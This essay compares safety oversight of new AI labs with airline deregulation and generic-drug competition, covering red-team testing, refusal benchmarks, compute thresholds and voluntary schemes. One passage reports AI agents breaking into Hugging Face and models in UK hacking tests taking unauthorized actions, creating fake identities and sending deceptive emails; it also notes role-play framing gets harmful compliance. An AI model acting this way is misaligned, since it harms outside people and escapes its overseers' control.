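The lab gave four outside organizations early access to its model. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI looked for dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. They found no ability that would meaningfully raise the risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Where they compared safeguards with those of existing models, they found none that were meaningfully weaker.

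Thinking Machines then trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same. These versions gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open-weight models give. The essay credits the method to OpenAI, which had used it on gpt-oss eleven months earlier. Here a new lab copied an incumbent's precaution faster than Meta copied Anthropic's safety framework.

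The model card also compares Inkling with models from older labs on FORTRESS, a benchmark that mixes requests for dangerous help with similar but harmless ones. One score measures how well a model resists the dangerous requests and the other measures how rarely it refuses the harmless ones, so higher is better on both.

| Model | Developer | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
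| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 96.0% | 55.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 82.4% | 98.1% |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 65.2% | 98.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 54.1% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 36.0% | 98.5% |

On this test Inkling was just ahead of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and well ahead of Google's closed model and most of the other open-weight models. That is a good result for a company less than 18 months old, and the opposite of what xAI's and DeepSeek's records would lead us to expect from a new lab. However, Thinking Machines published the comparison itself, and most of the safety benefit is lost if users remove Inkling's refusals. Axios reports that the lab used data from existing open models, including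 Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training. Inkling resisted far more harmful requests than Kimi did, so it doesn't seem to have inherited Kimi's weak refusals.

The lab's reason for releasing Inkling is less reassuring. It asked whether the weights would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models pose. OpenAI made the same marginal-risk argument for gpt-oss, and it makes the standard depend partly on what DeepSeek and Moonshot have released. Thinking Machines accepts that this approach must change as its models approach the frontier. It calls its essay a high-level framework and plans a more detailed one that covers when it would stop a release.

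Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found that the model card was much shorter than those American labs usually publish and contained almost no information about the training data. According to the card, Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests framed as role-play, and companies that use the model should add their own filters.

Thinking Machines has still published more than most of the new labs that are building general models.

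| Lab | Models released | Published on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Inkling, Inkling-Small and Inkling 2 Small | Model cards for the first two, results from four outside testers, outline of a release policy |
| Reflection | Beam 1.0 (October 16, 2026) | Promise in October 2025 to assess risks before release |
| SSI | None | None found (November 14, 2026) |
| Ineffable | None | None found (October 2026) |
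| AMI | None | No system card, as it had no model (October 2026) |

The dates for SSI, Ineffable and AMI show when FutureSearch searched for releases. An empty cell means less for these labs than for xAI, because a lab can't write a system card for a model it doesn't have. They could still publish a safety framework.

### Labs that want to automate AI research

A lab that automates AI research could affect safety without selling a chatbot. If its methods work, it can license them to established AI companies or agree to be acquired, and everyone's models may then improve too fast for safety research to keep up.

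Recursive is the most direct about this aim. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) reports that in May, Recursive had fewer than 30 employees and had not released a product. In July, it signed a $410 million agreement to run its research system on Amazon's cloud. "As our research loops run autonomously, that advantage will compound," its chief executive, Richard Socher, said in Amazon's announcement (2026).

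Noeri's AI changes the instructions, tools and models that a company uses for a task, but it explains each change and a person has to approve it, according to Dina (2026), in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*. This approval is a safeguard, but it takes time. If labs that let their systems run unattended get better results, Noeri's customers may ask for changes to be approved in batches or for small ones to go unchecked.

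Discovery Loop has close ties to an incumbent, Alphabet, which has invested in it and will supply computing power for at least its first year, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). FutureSearch expects the company mostly to use other labs' frontier models, but points out that a system that automates machine learning research can also train models. Google could benefit early if Discovery Loop succeeds.

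This kind of work can be dangerous long before a release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were testing an unreleased model. Even specialists lose track of such agents. Nolan reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its own hacking tests, including models creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards, but it didn't expect them to leave the test. A startup of 30 people that runs research agents around the clock may have fewer staff to notice such actions.

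### Which laws apply to a new lab

California, New York and the European Union decide which developers to cover partly by how much computation a developer uses to train a model. They count this in arithmetic operations, and the thresholds are so large that legislators write them as powers of ten.

| Rule | Training operations | Annual revenue | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About 10^23, under official guidelines | Any | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a summary of training data, with partial exemptions for open models |
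| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 | Any | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports |
| California's SB 53, frontier developers | More than 10^26 | Any | A short report on each new model, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers |
| California's SB 53, large frontier developers | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million | The duties above, a published safety framework and reports on risks from internal use |
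| New York's RAISE Act, large frontier developers, from January 2027 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours |

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice applies only to models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the EU AI Act's duties apply whether or not a lab signs.

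Thinking Machines has published enough to estimate where Inkling falls. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of data, that it processes. Inkling has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion of them on any one token, and Willison reports that it trained on 45 trillion tokens. So

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

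This estimate is about 10 percent above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a ninth of the Californian and New York threshold. It leaves out some of the work, such as reinforcement learning after the main training run, so the true figure could well be higher.

In Europe, Thinking Machines would therefore have to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. It would also lose the partial exemption for open models. The company could argue that Inkling doesn't pose a systemic risk despite its size, and its finding that the model is well below the frontier would support that argument. Several headings in Inkling's model card, such as "Data provenance" and "Curation methodologies", match the documentation form in the EU's Code of Practice, so European law probably influenced what this American lab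 published.

Inkling triggers none of the duties in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A successor trained with ten times as much computing power would make Thinking Machines a frontier developer in California, but the company would have to publish a safety framework only if it also earned more than $500 million a year. California can fine only frontier developers above that revenue threshold, so smaller ones face weaker enforcement as well as fewer duties.

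SSI is an even better example of what a revenue test misses. Suppose it uses Nvidia's money to train a model with 10^26 operations and keeps the model in-house. California would require SSI to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. It would not require a safety framework or reports on internal use, because SSI has no revenue. The report on each new model would not be due either, because that duty applies only when a developer releases the model. Most of the EU's duties also depend on a company bringing the model to market.

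The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Lawmakers later replaced that test with California's revenue threshold, which exempts a company that spends billions but has no revenue.

### Washington's voluntary schemes

The US government has preferred voluntary agreements. On August 4, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies met at the White House and agreed to a scheme that lets the government review a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. The administration doesn't plan to publish the text. Nolan's sources say the scheme covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, but that it doesn't clearly define either condition. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using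 tests that may be classified.

The scheme may reduce internal use, because developers' own employees would have limited access to a model during the review, according to an Axios report that Nolan cites. But companies submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and staff may already have been using them for months. A lab like SSI, which doesn't plan to launch anything soon, would have no reason to submit a model.

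Open-weight models appear to be outside the scheme, so Inkling and Beam would not be reviewed, and neither would their successors, however capable. The same would be true of the Chinese models that most worry the US government.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, but none of the labs founded since 2024 did. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

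- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including during training.
- A separate internal team checks that those controls work.
- An outside auditor checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and, as Gan noted, sets no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices. For them, the accord mostly confirmed what they were doing, and it contains no commitments for the new labs.

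Nvidia has invested in SSI, Ineffable, Recursive and Noeri, and could make outside audits a condition of its funding. That would be faster than passing a law, but Nvidia sells these labs their chips and has little commercial reason to slow them down.

### Do safety rules keep newcomers out?

Smaller labs complain that rules written by a few dominant companies will protect those companies. Nolan reports that only a handful of firms were present when officials discussed the August scheme. Small and open-source labs fear that customers will come to prefer government-approved closed models, so some see their exemption as a disadvantage. Companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

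Compliance costs are another possible barrier, because a small company needs many of the same audits and documents as a big one. Suppose a safety team, outside audits and a board committee cost a new lab $10 million a year. That is 9 percent of what Noeri has raised, but about 0.1 percent of SSI's $8 billion. A strict rule for all startups could do real damage, while one that applied only above 10^26 operations would mostly affect companies that can afford it. The paperwork is also getting cheaper. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, gives developers a model text they can copy for free.

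Other people worry that exemptions give newcomers an unfair advantage. Nolan notes that leaving open-weight models out of the August scheme could help companies catch up, since they face fewer obstacles. A lab that skips a 30-day review gains a month on its rivals, and Amodei says those rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Exemptions meant to spare small companies could also weaken Anthropic's precautions, because Anthropic could be released from its promises to delay if an exempt lab got close to the frontier without strong safeguards.

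Neither fear had clearly come true by late 2026. SSI, Ineffable, AMI, Recursive and Noeri raised nearly $8 billion that year, after SB 53 took effect, so the law didn't stop investors from backing new labs. But most of its duties don't apply to these companies, so their fundraising is weak evidence of what stricter rules would do. Thinking Machines and Reflection weren't close to the frontier either, despite their lighter duties, because computing power and skilled staff are much bigger obstacles than compliance paperwork.

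The two concerns conflict less than they seem to, because a rule can exempt small labs without exempting large ones that have no sales. New York's original spending test would probably have exempted Noeri but covered SSI once it began training at the scale Nvidia's investment allows.

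## US airlines after deregulation in 1978

Most AI labs founded since 2024 fall below the thresholds in American safety laws. New jet airlines in the United States have never had such an exemption. Since 1978 they have been free to choose their routes and fares but have had to satisfy the same federal safety inspectors as the established airlines. Their record shows what happened when the government let in new competitors and kept its safety rules.

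### What the 1978 Act changed

Before 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. *Airline Safety After Deregulation* (Oster, 2012) reports that the board rarely let an airline onto a route that another already served, and admitted virtually no new airlines to scheduled interstate service. The board also made airlines keep flying unprofitable routes to small towns. The Airline Deregulation Act phased out these controls over about five years. Some of the airlines that then entered, such as People Express, were completely new. Others had experience, including Southwest, which had flown only within Texas, and World Airways, which had flown charters.

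The Act left safety with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Before its first flight, a new airline still needs approval from the Department of Transportation, which checks its managers, finances and willingness to follow the rules, and from the FAA, which checks its aircraft, manuals, facilities and staff. The FAA then inspects the airline for as long as it operates. *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* (McKenzie, 1991) defends deregulation on the grounds that the government stopped regulating fares and routes but continued to regulate safety.

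The rules for jet airlines stayed much the same, but the FAA enforced them less. The number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) cites an estimate that the number of inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5 over the same years. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, criticized the FAA for this in 1987. GAO's *Aviation Safety* reports that the FAA cut its inspection force by 250 between 1981 and 1983 and gave priority to certifying new airlines, while existing ones had trouble complying with the rules. If safety had suffered in these years, it would have been hard to tell whether competition or weak inspection was the cause.

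### Were the new airlines more dangerous?

Arnold Barnett of MIT and Mary Higgins made the best-known comparison of new and established airlines by estimating a passenger's chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight. *Airline Safety* (Higgins, 1987), the thesis behind their joint paper, explains that this chance is calculated by adding up the fraction of passengers who died on each flight and dividing by the number of flights. A crash that kills everyone on board counts as 1 and a crash that kills half counts as 0.5, whatever the size of the plane.

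Higgins found three fatal accidents among 17 new jet airlines. An Air Florida crash in January 1982 killed 70 of 74 passengers, which counts as 0.95. A World Airways accident later that month killed 2 of 196, which counts as 0.01. In 1985 a Midwest Express crash killed all 31 passengers. The total is 1.96, and the new airlines had flown about 1.67 million flights, so the risk was

1.96 / 1,670,000 ≈ 1 in 855,000.

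The joint paper, published in 1989, covered 19 new airlines and found almost the same result. According to *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991), a review of the research, the paper's figures for 1979 to 1986 were 1 death in 870,000 flights on the new airlines and 1 in 11.8 million on the established ones. The risk of death per flight was nearly 14 times as high on the new airlines. The risk for all the airlines was 1 in 7.4 million, which implies that the new ones flew about 5 percent of the flights and accounted for about 40 percent of the risk.

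These figures depend on very few crashes. Only 3 of the 19 new airlines had a fatal accident, and each had one. People Express flew more than 500,000 flights without killing a passenger. Higgins calculated that if the new airlines had been as safe as the old ones, they would have had about a 1 percent chance of having the equivalent of two total crashes. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but two airlines account for nearly all of it. Without one of those two airlines' crashes, the new airlines would still have been about six times as dangerous as the old ones.

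The result also depends on which flights and airlines are counted. Higgins left out an Arrow Air crash in December 1985 because the flight was a military charter. Including it would have made the new airlines look much worse. On the other hand, Air Florida had been flying within Florida before 1978, and Higgins treated it as new only because its traffic had grown more than fivefold.

Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler of Berkeley reached a more favorable conclusion after comparing 25 new airlines with 20 established ones from 1982 to 1985. They looked at accidents, near collisions, FAA inspection results and maintenance spending. They couldn't show that the new airlines were less safe, and found weak evidence that these spent relatively more on maintenance. William Evans studied 105 airlines from 1971 to 1987. By Rose's calculation, his results imply that new airlines had 56 percent fewer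 accidents than established ones, other things equal. Evans suggested that regulators may have watched the new airlines more closely.

The studies disagree partly because they count different events. Kanafani, Keeler and Evans looked at all accidents, which in official statistics include flights on which one person breaks a bone. Accidents are far more common than fatal crashes, so a single disaster affects the comparison less, but accident rates may be a poor measure of the risk of dying. Barnett tested this in the *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, which the FAA produced after a crash in 1996. Among major US airlines from 1990 to early 1996, those with more nonfatal accidents had, if anything, a slightly lower death risk.

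A second wave of new airlines in the 1990s had a worse safety record than older airlines, including on minor events. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996) found that large airlines in their first five years had more than four times the accident rate of older ones and about twice the rate of incidents, which are less serious events such as engine malfunctions.

| Period | Measure | New | Established | Source |
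|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–86 | Chance of dying on a random flight | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 11.8 million | Barnett and Higgins |
| 1979–85 | Fatal accidents per million departures | 1.49 | 0.22 | Oster |
| 1990–94 | Accidents per 100,000 departures, large airlines | 1.35 | 0.30 | GAO |
| 1990–94 | Incidents per 100,000 departures, large airlines | 11.5 | 5.1 | GAO |
| 1991–95 | Accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, jet airlines | 7.59 | 5.05 | Savage |

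The accident rate for new large airlines in the 1990s is based on about four accidents at 3 of the 29 companies. The FAA also took enforcement action against new large airlines about eight times as often per departure as against old ones. It inspected them about three times as often, which would explain some of that difference but probably not all.

Inexperience is a plausible cause of the completely new airlines' higher death rate. Rose found that more experienced airlines had fewer incidents and fewer fatal accidents. In Oster's figures for 1979 to 1985, airlines that had previously flown charters or within one state had 0.01 passenger deaths per million boardings, established airlines had 0.30, and completely new airlines had 1.12. But the former charter and single-state airlines' rate had been 12.47 in the 1970s, and one or two crashes can change a small group's rate that much.

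Fast growth may matter as much as inexperience. The incident rate at new large airlines more than tripled between their first and second years, whereas inexperience alone should have made the first year the worst. FAA officials told GAO that fleets may have expanded faster than the companies could train staff and maintain aircraft.

### Commuter airlines and people who stopped driving

Deregulation also let the big airlines stop serving small towns, where commuter airlines with smaller planes often replaced them. Commuter airlines operated under lighter safety rules, and from 1979 to 1985 they had 1.27 passenger deaths per million boardings, compared with 0.38 on the largest established airlines.

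The change did less harm than these figures suggest, as Oster and Kurt Zorn showed in a study that Rose describes. The 20 largest commuter airlines did most of the replacing, and their rate was only 0.67. Their flights also made fewer stops, which matters because most crashes happen near takeoff or landing. In a sample of 60 routes, the average trip had involved 1.59 flights on a jet and involved 1.30 on a commuter plane. The risk per million trips therefore went from

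0.38 × 1.59 = 0.60 to 0.67 × 1.30 = 0.87.

Passengers on these routes were somewhat less safe than before, but driving the same distance was at least twice as dangerous as taking the commuter plane.

In 1978, after years of work unrelated to deregulation, the FAA had tightened its rules for commuter airlines, including those on pilots, training and maintenance. The 20 largest companies already met the new requirements, and their death rate barely fell at first, from 0.69 to 0.67. Among companies outside the top 50, it fell from 13.3 to 4.1. We would expect this if a higher legal minimum mainly affects the worst firms. Savage attributes more of the improvement to better aircraft, since commuter airlines were replacing piston engines with more reliable turboprops. Both probably helped, but better aircraft alone don't easily explain why the largest companies improved so little before the mid-1980s.

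Lower fares also led some people to fly instead of drive. Savage estimates that deregulation caused 9 to 12 extra deaths a year in the air, only 1.3 of them due to new jet airlines, and prevented 200 to 300 on the roads. McKenzie and a colleague put the number of lives saved at just under 1,700 a year, which Rose considers implausible because it would mean that former drivers made up most of the growth in air travel. McKenzie's conservative estimate is 27, which is still more than the extra deaths Savage calculates. New airlines may therefore have made the average flight slightly more dangerous but travelers safer overall.

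### Did established airlines become less careful?

The new airlines' own crashes are the composition effect. The response effect would show up in the safety record of the established airlines, which kept improving. From 1971 to 1978, the death risk on domestic jets was 1 in 2.5 million flights. Over the next eight years, the risk on the established airlines was less than a quarter of that.

Accident rates had been falling since the 1950s, however, so the question is whether deregulation slowed the decline. Rose (1987), in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, fitted a trend to the accident record from 1955 to 1986. After deregulation, accidents were about 30 percent below the trend. The rate per departure was also below trend, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Rose extended the data to 1990, she still found no significant effect of deregulation, although accident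 rates in the last four years were slightly above the earlier trend.

With six more years of data, Savage found that the accident rate for large airlines stopped falling around 1980 and by 1996 was well above the trend of the 1960s and 1970s. Deaths per passenger mile kept falling roughly in line with their earlier trend until a series of severe crashes from 1994 to 1996. Part of that decline came from longer flights, which add miles without adding takeoffs.

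Savage doubts that deregulation stopped the improvement in accident rates. Jets and better air traffic control had made flying much safer in the 1960s and 1970s, and no comparable advance followed. In 1996 airlines were still flying many of the same types of plane as in 1980. Deregulation could be blamed if it had held back new technology, but Savage considers that speculative.

The causes of accidents are more informative than the totals, because an airline that cut corners on maintenance should have had more mechanical failures. Oster and Zorn found that the established airlines' accident rate fell by 54 percent from 1970–78 to 1979–85, and that their rate of accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71 percent. In a study of 42 jet engines at seven airlines, Mark Kennet found that airlines waited longer between overhauls after deregulation but that engines were no more likely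 to shut down. Airlines may have cut spending on maintenance that did little for safety.

There were some warning signs, though. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, cite reports that pilots were less experienced on average, especially at smaller airlines, because growing demand had forced companies to hire quickly. In a 1986 survey by the pilots' union, half of respondents said their aircraft had too many deferred repairs, and ten percent said their employers frequently pressed them to fly with required equipment out of order. Savage notes that the union was not an unbiased source. He also thinks maintenance and training from better years can protect an airline for a while after it cuts spending, so accidents may come later.

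These studies are good evidence that competition caused no large decline in the established airlines' safety, but weak evidence on whether it caused any improvement. McKenzie suggests new airlines could have made the established ones safer, because deregulation brought these airlines more passengers and therefore more flying experience, which seems to reduce accidents. But the studies don't show that this happened. They compare the years before and after 1978, and technology, fuel prices and air traffic control also changed over that period. They don't compare established airlines that faced new rivals with similar ones that didn't.

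### Do less profitable airlines have more accidents?

Critics of deregulation expected new competitors to push down fares and profits until airlines cut spending on safety. Economic theory partly supports this fear. The owners of an airline close to bankruptcy may gamble by cutting maintenance, because they keep the savings if nothing goes wrong and can lose only their investment if a plane crashes.

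Rose tested this in a 1990 study of 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986. She measured profit by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating expenses. A rise of 5 percentage points, for example from 5 to 10 percent, was associated with about 5 percent fewer accidents the following year and more than 15 percent fewer fatal accidents. Evans found a similar effect on total accidents at nearly 100 airlines.

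The effect was mostly at small and medium-sized airlines. In incident data from the 1980s, the same rise in margin was associated with about 20 percent fewer incidents at the smallest airlines in the study and 10 to 12 percent fewer at medium-sized ones. The largest airlines had more incidents when profits were higher. Rose suggests that big airlines find it easier to borrow in bad years, and that regulators and the public may watch them more closely. If so, competition was more likely to reduce care at a struggling newcomer than at a large incumbent.

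The link between profits and accidents is not very strong evidence about deregulation, because about three-quarters of Rose's observations come from before 1978. Savage points out that the link could come from the 1960s and 1970s, when richer airlines could buy safer jets sooner. In the main model, the result for total accidents was significant only at the 10 percent level. Still, pilots at airlines that lost money in the early 1980s were more likely to think that deregulation had harmed safety. Savage believes the country was lucky to avoid a major crash at an airline that was about to fail.

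### ValuJet Flight 592

ValuJet began flying in October 1993 with two aircraft and had 47 about two years later. It relied on outside contractors for heavy maintenance, including SabreTech, a company in Miami.

The FAA knew ValuJet had problems. In October 1994 its inspectors found 35 violations, including more than 140 flights by a plane with a leaking hydraulic line. The fine for the two most serious violations was $8,500. A second detailed inspection, in September 1995, found 58 violations. Through the end of 1994, the airline had an incident rate 40 percent above the average for new large airlines, but the FAA inspected it about a third as often as the others. The agency began a special review in February 1996 and had a preliminary list of 130 findings by May 6.

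Five days later, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire and crashed in the Everglades about ten minutes after leaving Miami, killing all 110 people on board. The NTSB's accident report, *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997), traces the fire to oxygen generators in the cargo hold. These canisters supply passengers' emergency masks through a chemical reaction that gives off intense heat. SabreTech had removed them from other ValuJet planes and handed them over for shipment without packing or identifying them properly, and at least one went off in the hold.

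The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, blamed ValuJet for failing to supervise its contractor, SabreTech. SabreTech's training manager had learned ValuJet's procedures from a ValuJet employee and then taught them to 45 colleagues in a two-hour course. Neither company trained SabreTech's staff to recognize or ship hazardous materials. ValuJet's managers disagreed about the rules. The airline's operations manual said it didn't carry hazardous materials, but its former president testified that it moved hazardous aircraft parts every day and called the problem a "paperwork discrepancy". In 1999 a federal grand jury charged SabreTech and three employees with crimes including conspiracy to make false statements to the FAA. The grand jury alleged that they had put the company's short-term business interests ahead of public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999).

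The NTSB also blamed the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in this type of cargo hold. The NTSB had recommended action on the problem in 1988, Lopez reported in Flight International. Established airlines flew planes with the same kind of hold, so the legal minimum was too low for them as well. In 1998 the FAA ordered airlines to install the equipment, so the new airline's disaster made established airlines safer too.

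In June 1996 the FAA got ValuJet to suspend all flights. The airline resumed flying on September 30, at first with no more than nine aircraft. An FAA review that month recommended watching every new airline more closely for at least its first five years. Until then, national inspection guidelines had not distinguished between new and established airlines. Congress also removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's mission, because critics thought this role had made the agency too friendly to the companies it inspected.

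The FAA was slower to change how it inspected newer airlines. In the late 1990s, it introduced a system that looked for weaknesses in how an airline managed safety. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2005) reports that by 2005 the system covered seven long-established airlines and nine others. Another 99 passenger airlines, which carried about 200 million people in 2004, were still under other inspection programs.

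### What a crash costs an airline

Airlines have strong reasons to avoid crashes even without inspectors. Pilots' own lives are at stake, and the NTSB usually works out the cause of a crash. Crashes are also widely reported, and the public learns which airline was involved. Barnett counted front-page stories in the New York Times over a year from October 1988 and found 138 per 1,000 deaths on commercial jets, compared with 1.7 per 1,000 homicides and 0.02 per 1,000 cancer deaths.

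Owners lose money too, though less than one might expect. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman studied share prices after 62 fatal accidents with passengers on board between 1962 and 1985. The airline's value fell by an average of 1.3 percent on the first trading day after the accident, and by about $12 million over two days in 1990 dollars. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found a larger loss, about 2.3 percent over two days, when the pilots were at fault. They estimated that higher insurance costs explained a third to a half of that loss.

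Insurers seem to penalize airlines for crashes but may do little to prevent them. Moses and Savage say that premiums usually depend on the whole industry's record. An insurer that raises an airline's premium only after a crash gives the airline little warning.

Passengers react only briefly to fatal crashes. After deregulation, an airline that had a fatal crash lost a total of about 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic over the next four months, according to Borenstein and Zimmerman's study of 13 accidents. They found virtually no effect before 1978. Passengers may have become more responsive because they had more airlines to choose from, but the estimate is very imprecise. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about a third of the people who would normally have booked a DC-10 flight avoided the plane for the first two weeks, but bookings were back to within 10 percent of normal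 within eight weeks.

Passengers may care about safety despite this weak reaction. Rose points out that they may learn little from one crash about an airline they already knew carried some risk. They can't learn much from past records either. The FAA's study ranked eight major airlines by death risk in three overlapping decades, and the airline that came first in one decade was in the bottom half in both of the others. ValuJet's passengers had even less information, since the most serious problems were in inspection reports and maintenance records.

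Airlines gain little when a competitor crashes. After the eight deadliest accidents in Borenstein and Zimmerman's study of the deregulated years, other airlines may have gained about 1 percent more traffic for a month, and their share prices didn't change. An airline has good reason to avoid a crash, but there is little sign that it can win many customers by being safer than its rivals.

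## Medicines from generic makers and pharmacy chains

A patient who takes a weak antibiotic may never suspect it, whereas everyone learns which airline was flying after a plane crash. A lasting infection may mean that the drug was bad or that the illness was viral, and a patient who recovers may have done so without the drug's help. Buyers can check the brand, packaging and expiry date, but these reveal little about how carefully the manufacturer worked.

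Economists have studied two kinds of entry into the medicine market. In the United States, generic makers copy drugs whose patents have expired and compete mostly on price. In India and Uganda, new sellers with a reputation for genuine medicine opened next to small local shops. The American evidence mostly suggests that competition lowered quality, while in India and Uganda it raised quality at rival shops.

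### How a generic drug reaches the American market

Before 1984, a company that wanted to sell a copy of a drug in the United States generally had to run its own clinical trials. *The Future of Biologics* reports that only 2 of 13 top drugs faced a generic competitor between 1976 and 1982. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 allowed the company to show instead that its copy contains the same active ingredient and is bioequivalent, meaning it produces the same levels of the drug in the blood. Patents on an estimated 13 major drugs expired between 1990 and 1993, and 11 of those drugs had generic competitors within two months.

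The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls what a generic maker produces more tightly than how it produces it. *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry may put patients at serious health risk* (Roddel, 2018) explains that the FDA's manufacturing rules require a company to train its employees, for example, but don't specify how rigorously. George Ball, who studies drug manufacturing at Indiana University, described the result to a US Senate committee in *Prescription for Trouble* (Ball, 2025). He contrasts a firm with well-trained staff and good equipment with one that has poorly trained staff and poorly calibrated machines. Both can make a drug of the same design, and virtually nobody who buys, prescribes or takes it can tell the two versions apart.

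Suppose the careful firm spends 4 cents on each tablet and the careless one spends 3. If competition pushes the price down to 3.5 cents, the careful firm loses half a cent on every tablet it sells. It could charge more if buyers knew its tablets were better, but they don't, so it has to cut its costs or leave the market.

### Did competition among generic makers lower quality?

The first big scandal came in 1989, five years after the Act, when the FDA learned that some generic makers had falsified data and given money to the FDA chemists who reviewed their applications. One company, Vitarine, admitted submitting samples of a brand-name drug in place of its own. That September, the Los Angeles Times reported that FDA officials had found only 2 of 12 generic makers free of problems. One company had changed how it processed an epilepsy drug, which could have left patients with too little of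 it in their blood. Another had labeled a powerful tranquilizer as an antihistamine, and a boy who took it ended up in the hospital. According to Lachman Consultants' *Whoda Thunk* (2014), courts convicted 22 companies and 70 people from the industry and the FDA.

According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Drug Bureau Chief Defends FDA on Payoffs* (1989), FDA commissioner Frank Young partly blamed the companies, saying they had put "tremendous pressure" on reviewers after the 1984 reforms. But some of the suspected fraud was older than the Act. The Los Angeles Times' *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported* describes a 1982 letter to another generic maker, Bolar, from a laboratory that had doubts about a product it was testing. The convictions don't show that generic makers were less honest than brand-name companies, because investigators were looking for fraud among generic makers.

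Congress responded with the Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992, which lets the FDA ban convicted people from working for drug companies in any role. Much of the law also covers brand-name companies, so misconduct by newer firms raised the minimum legal standard for established ones. The ValuJet crash had the same effect on airlines.

A second scandal involved Ranbaxy, an Indian company that sold generics in the United States. In May 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felony charges, according to *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (Florence, Luce and colleagues, 2013). It admitted selling adulterated drugs from two Indian factories and making false statements to the FDA. Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million. The Alaska Department of Law reported that the civil case covered 26 products, some made as early as April 2003, ten years before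 the guilty plea. The case shows how long a company could hide bad manufacturing, but one case isn't enough to show how common the problem was or whether price competition caused it.

Woodcock and Wosinska, who both worked at the FDA's drug center, blame economic incentives for the repeated shortages of generic sterile injectables. The Hamilton Project (2023) calls these drugs the staple of hospital care. They include cancer treatments, anesthetics and epinephrine for emergencies. Factories have to keep them free of microbes, which requires expensive equipment and constant maintenance. Hospitals can't see which manufacturers spend more on this, so they have little reason to pay those manufacturers more. Companies therefore gain little from modernizing a factory or keeping spare capacity. When a production line fails, its owner may have to stop making several drugs at once, and competitors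 can't quickly make up the lost supply.

In 2011, 251 drugs went into shortage in the United States, about 73 percent of them sterile injectables. The pattern fits Woodcock and Wosinska's argument, but shortages are an indirect measure of quality. A company that closes a contaminated line may cause a shortage, but it also protects patients from contamination. Brookings' *Drug shortages* notes that second suppliers, spare capacity and stockpiles can all keep a production failure from becoming a shortage, so the number of shortages also depends on how well the industry prepares for such failures.

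Ball, Shah and Wowak (2018), in *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry*, tested the effect of competition more directly. They examined 939 recalls by 64 companies from 2002 to 2014 and used the FDA's list of approved drugs to measure how much competition the products faced. More competition was associated with more recalls for defects that could kill or harm patients and fewer recalls for minor problems such as small labeling errors.

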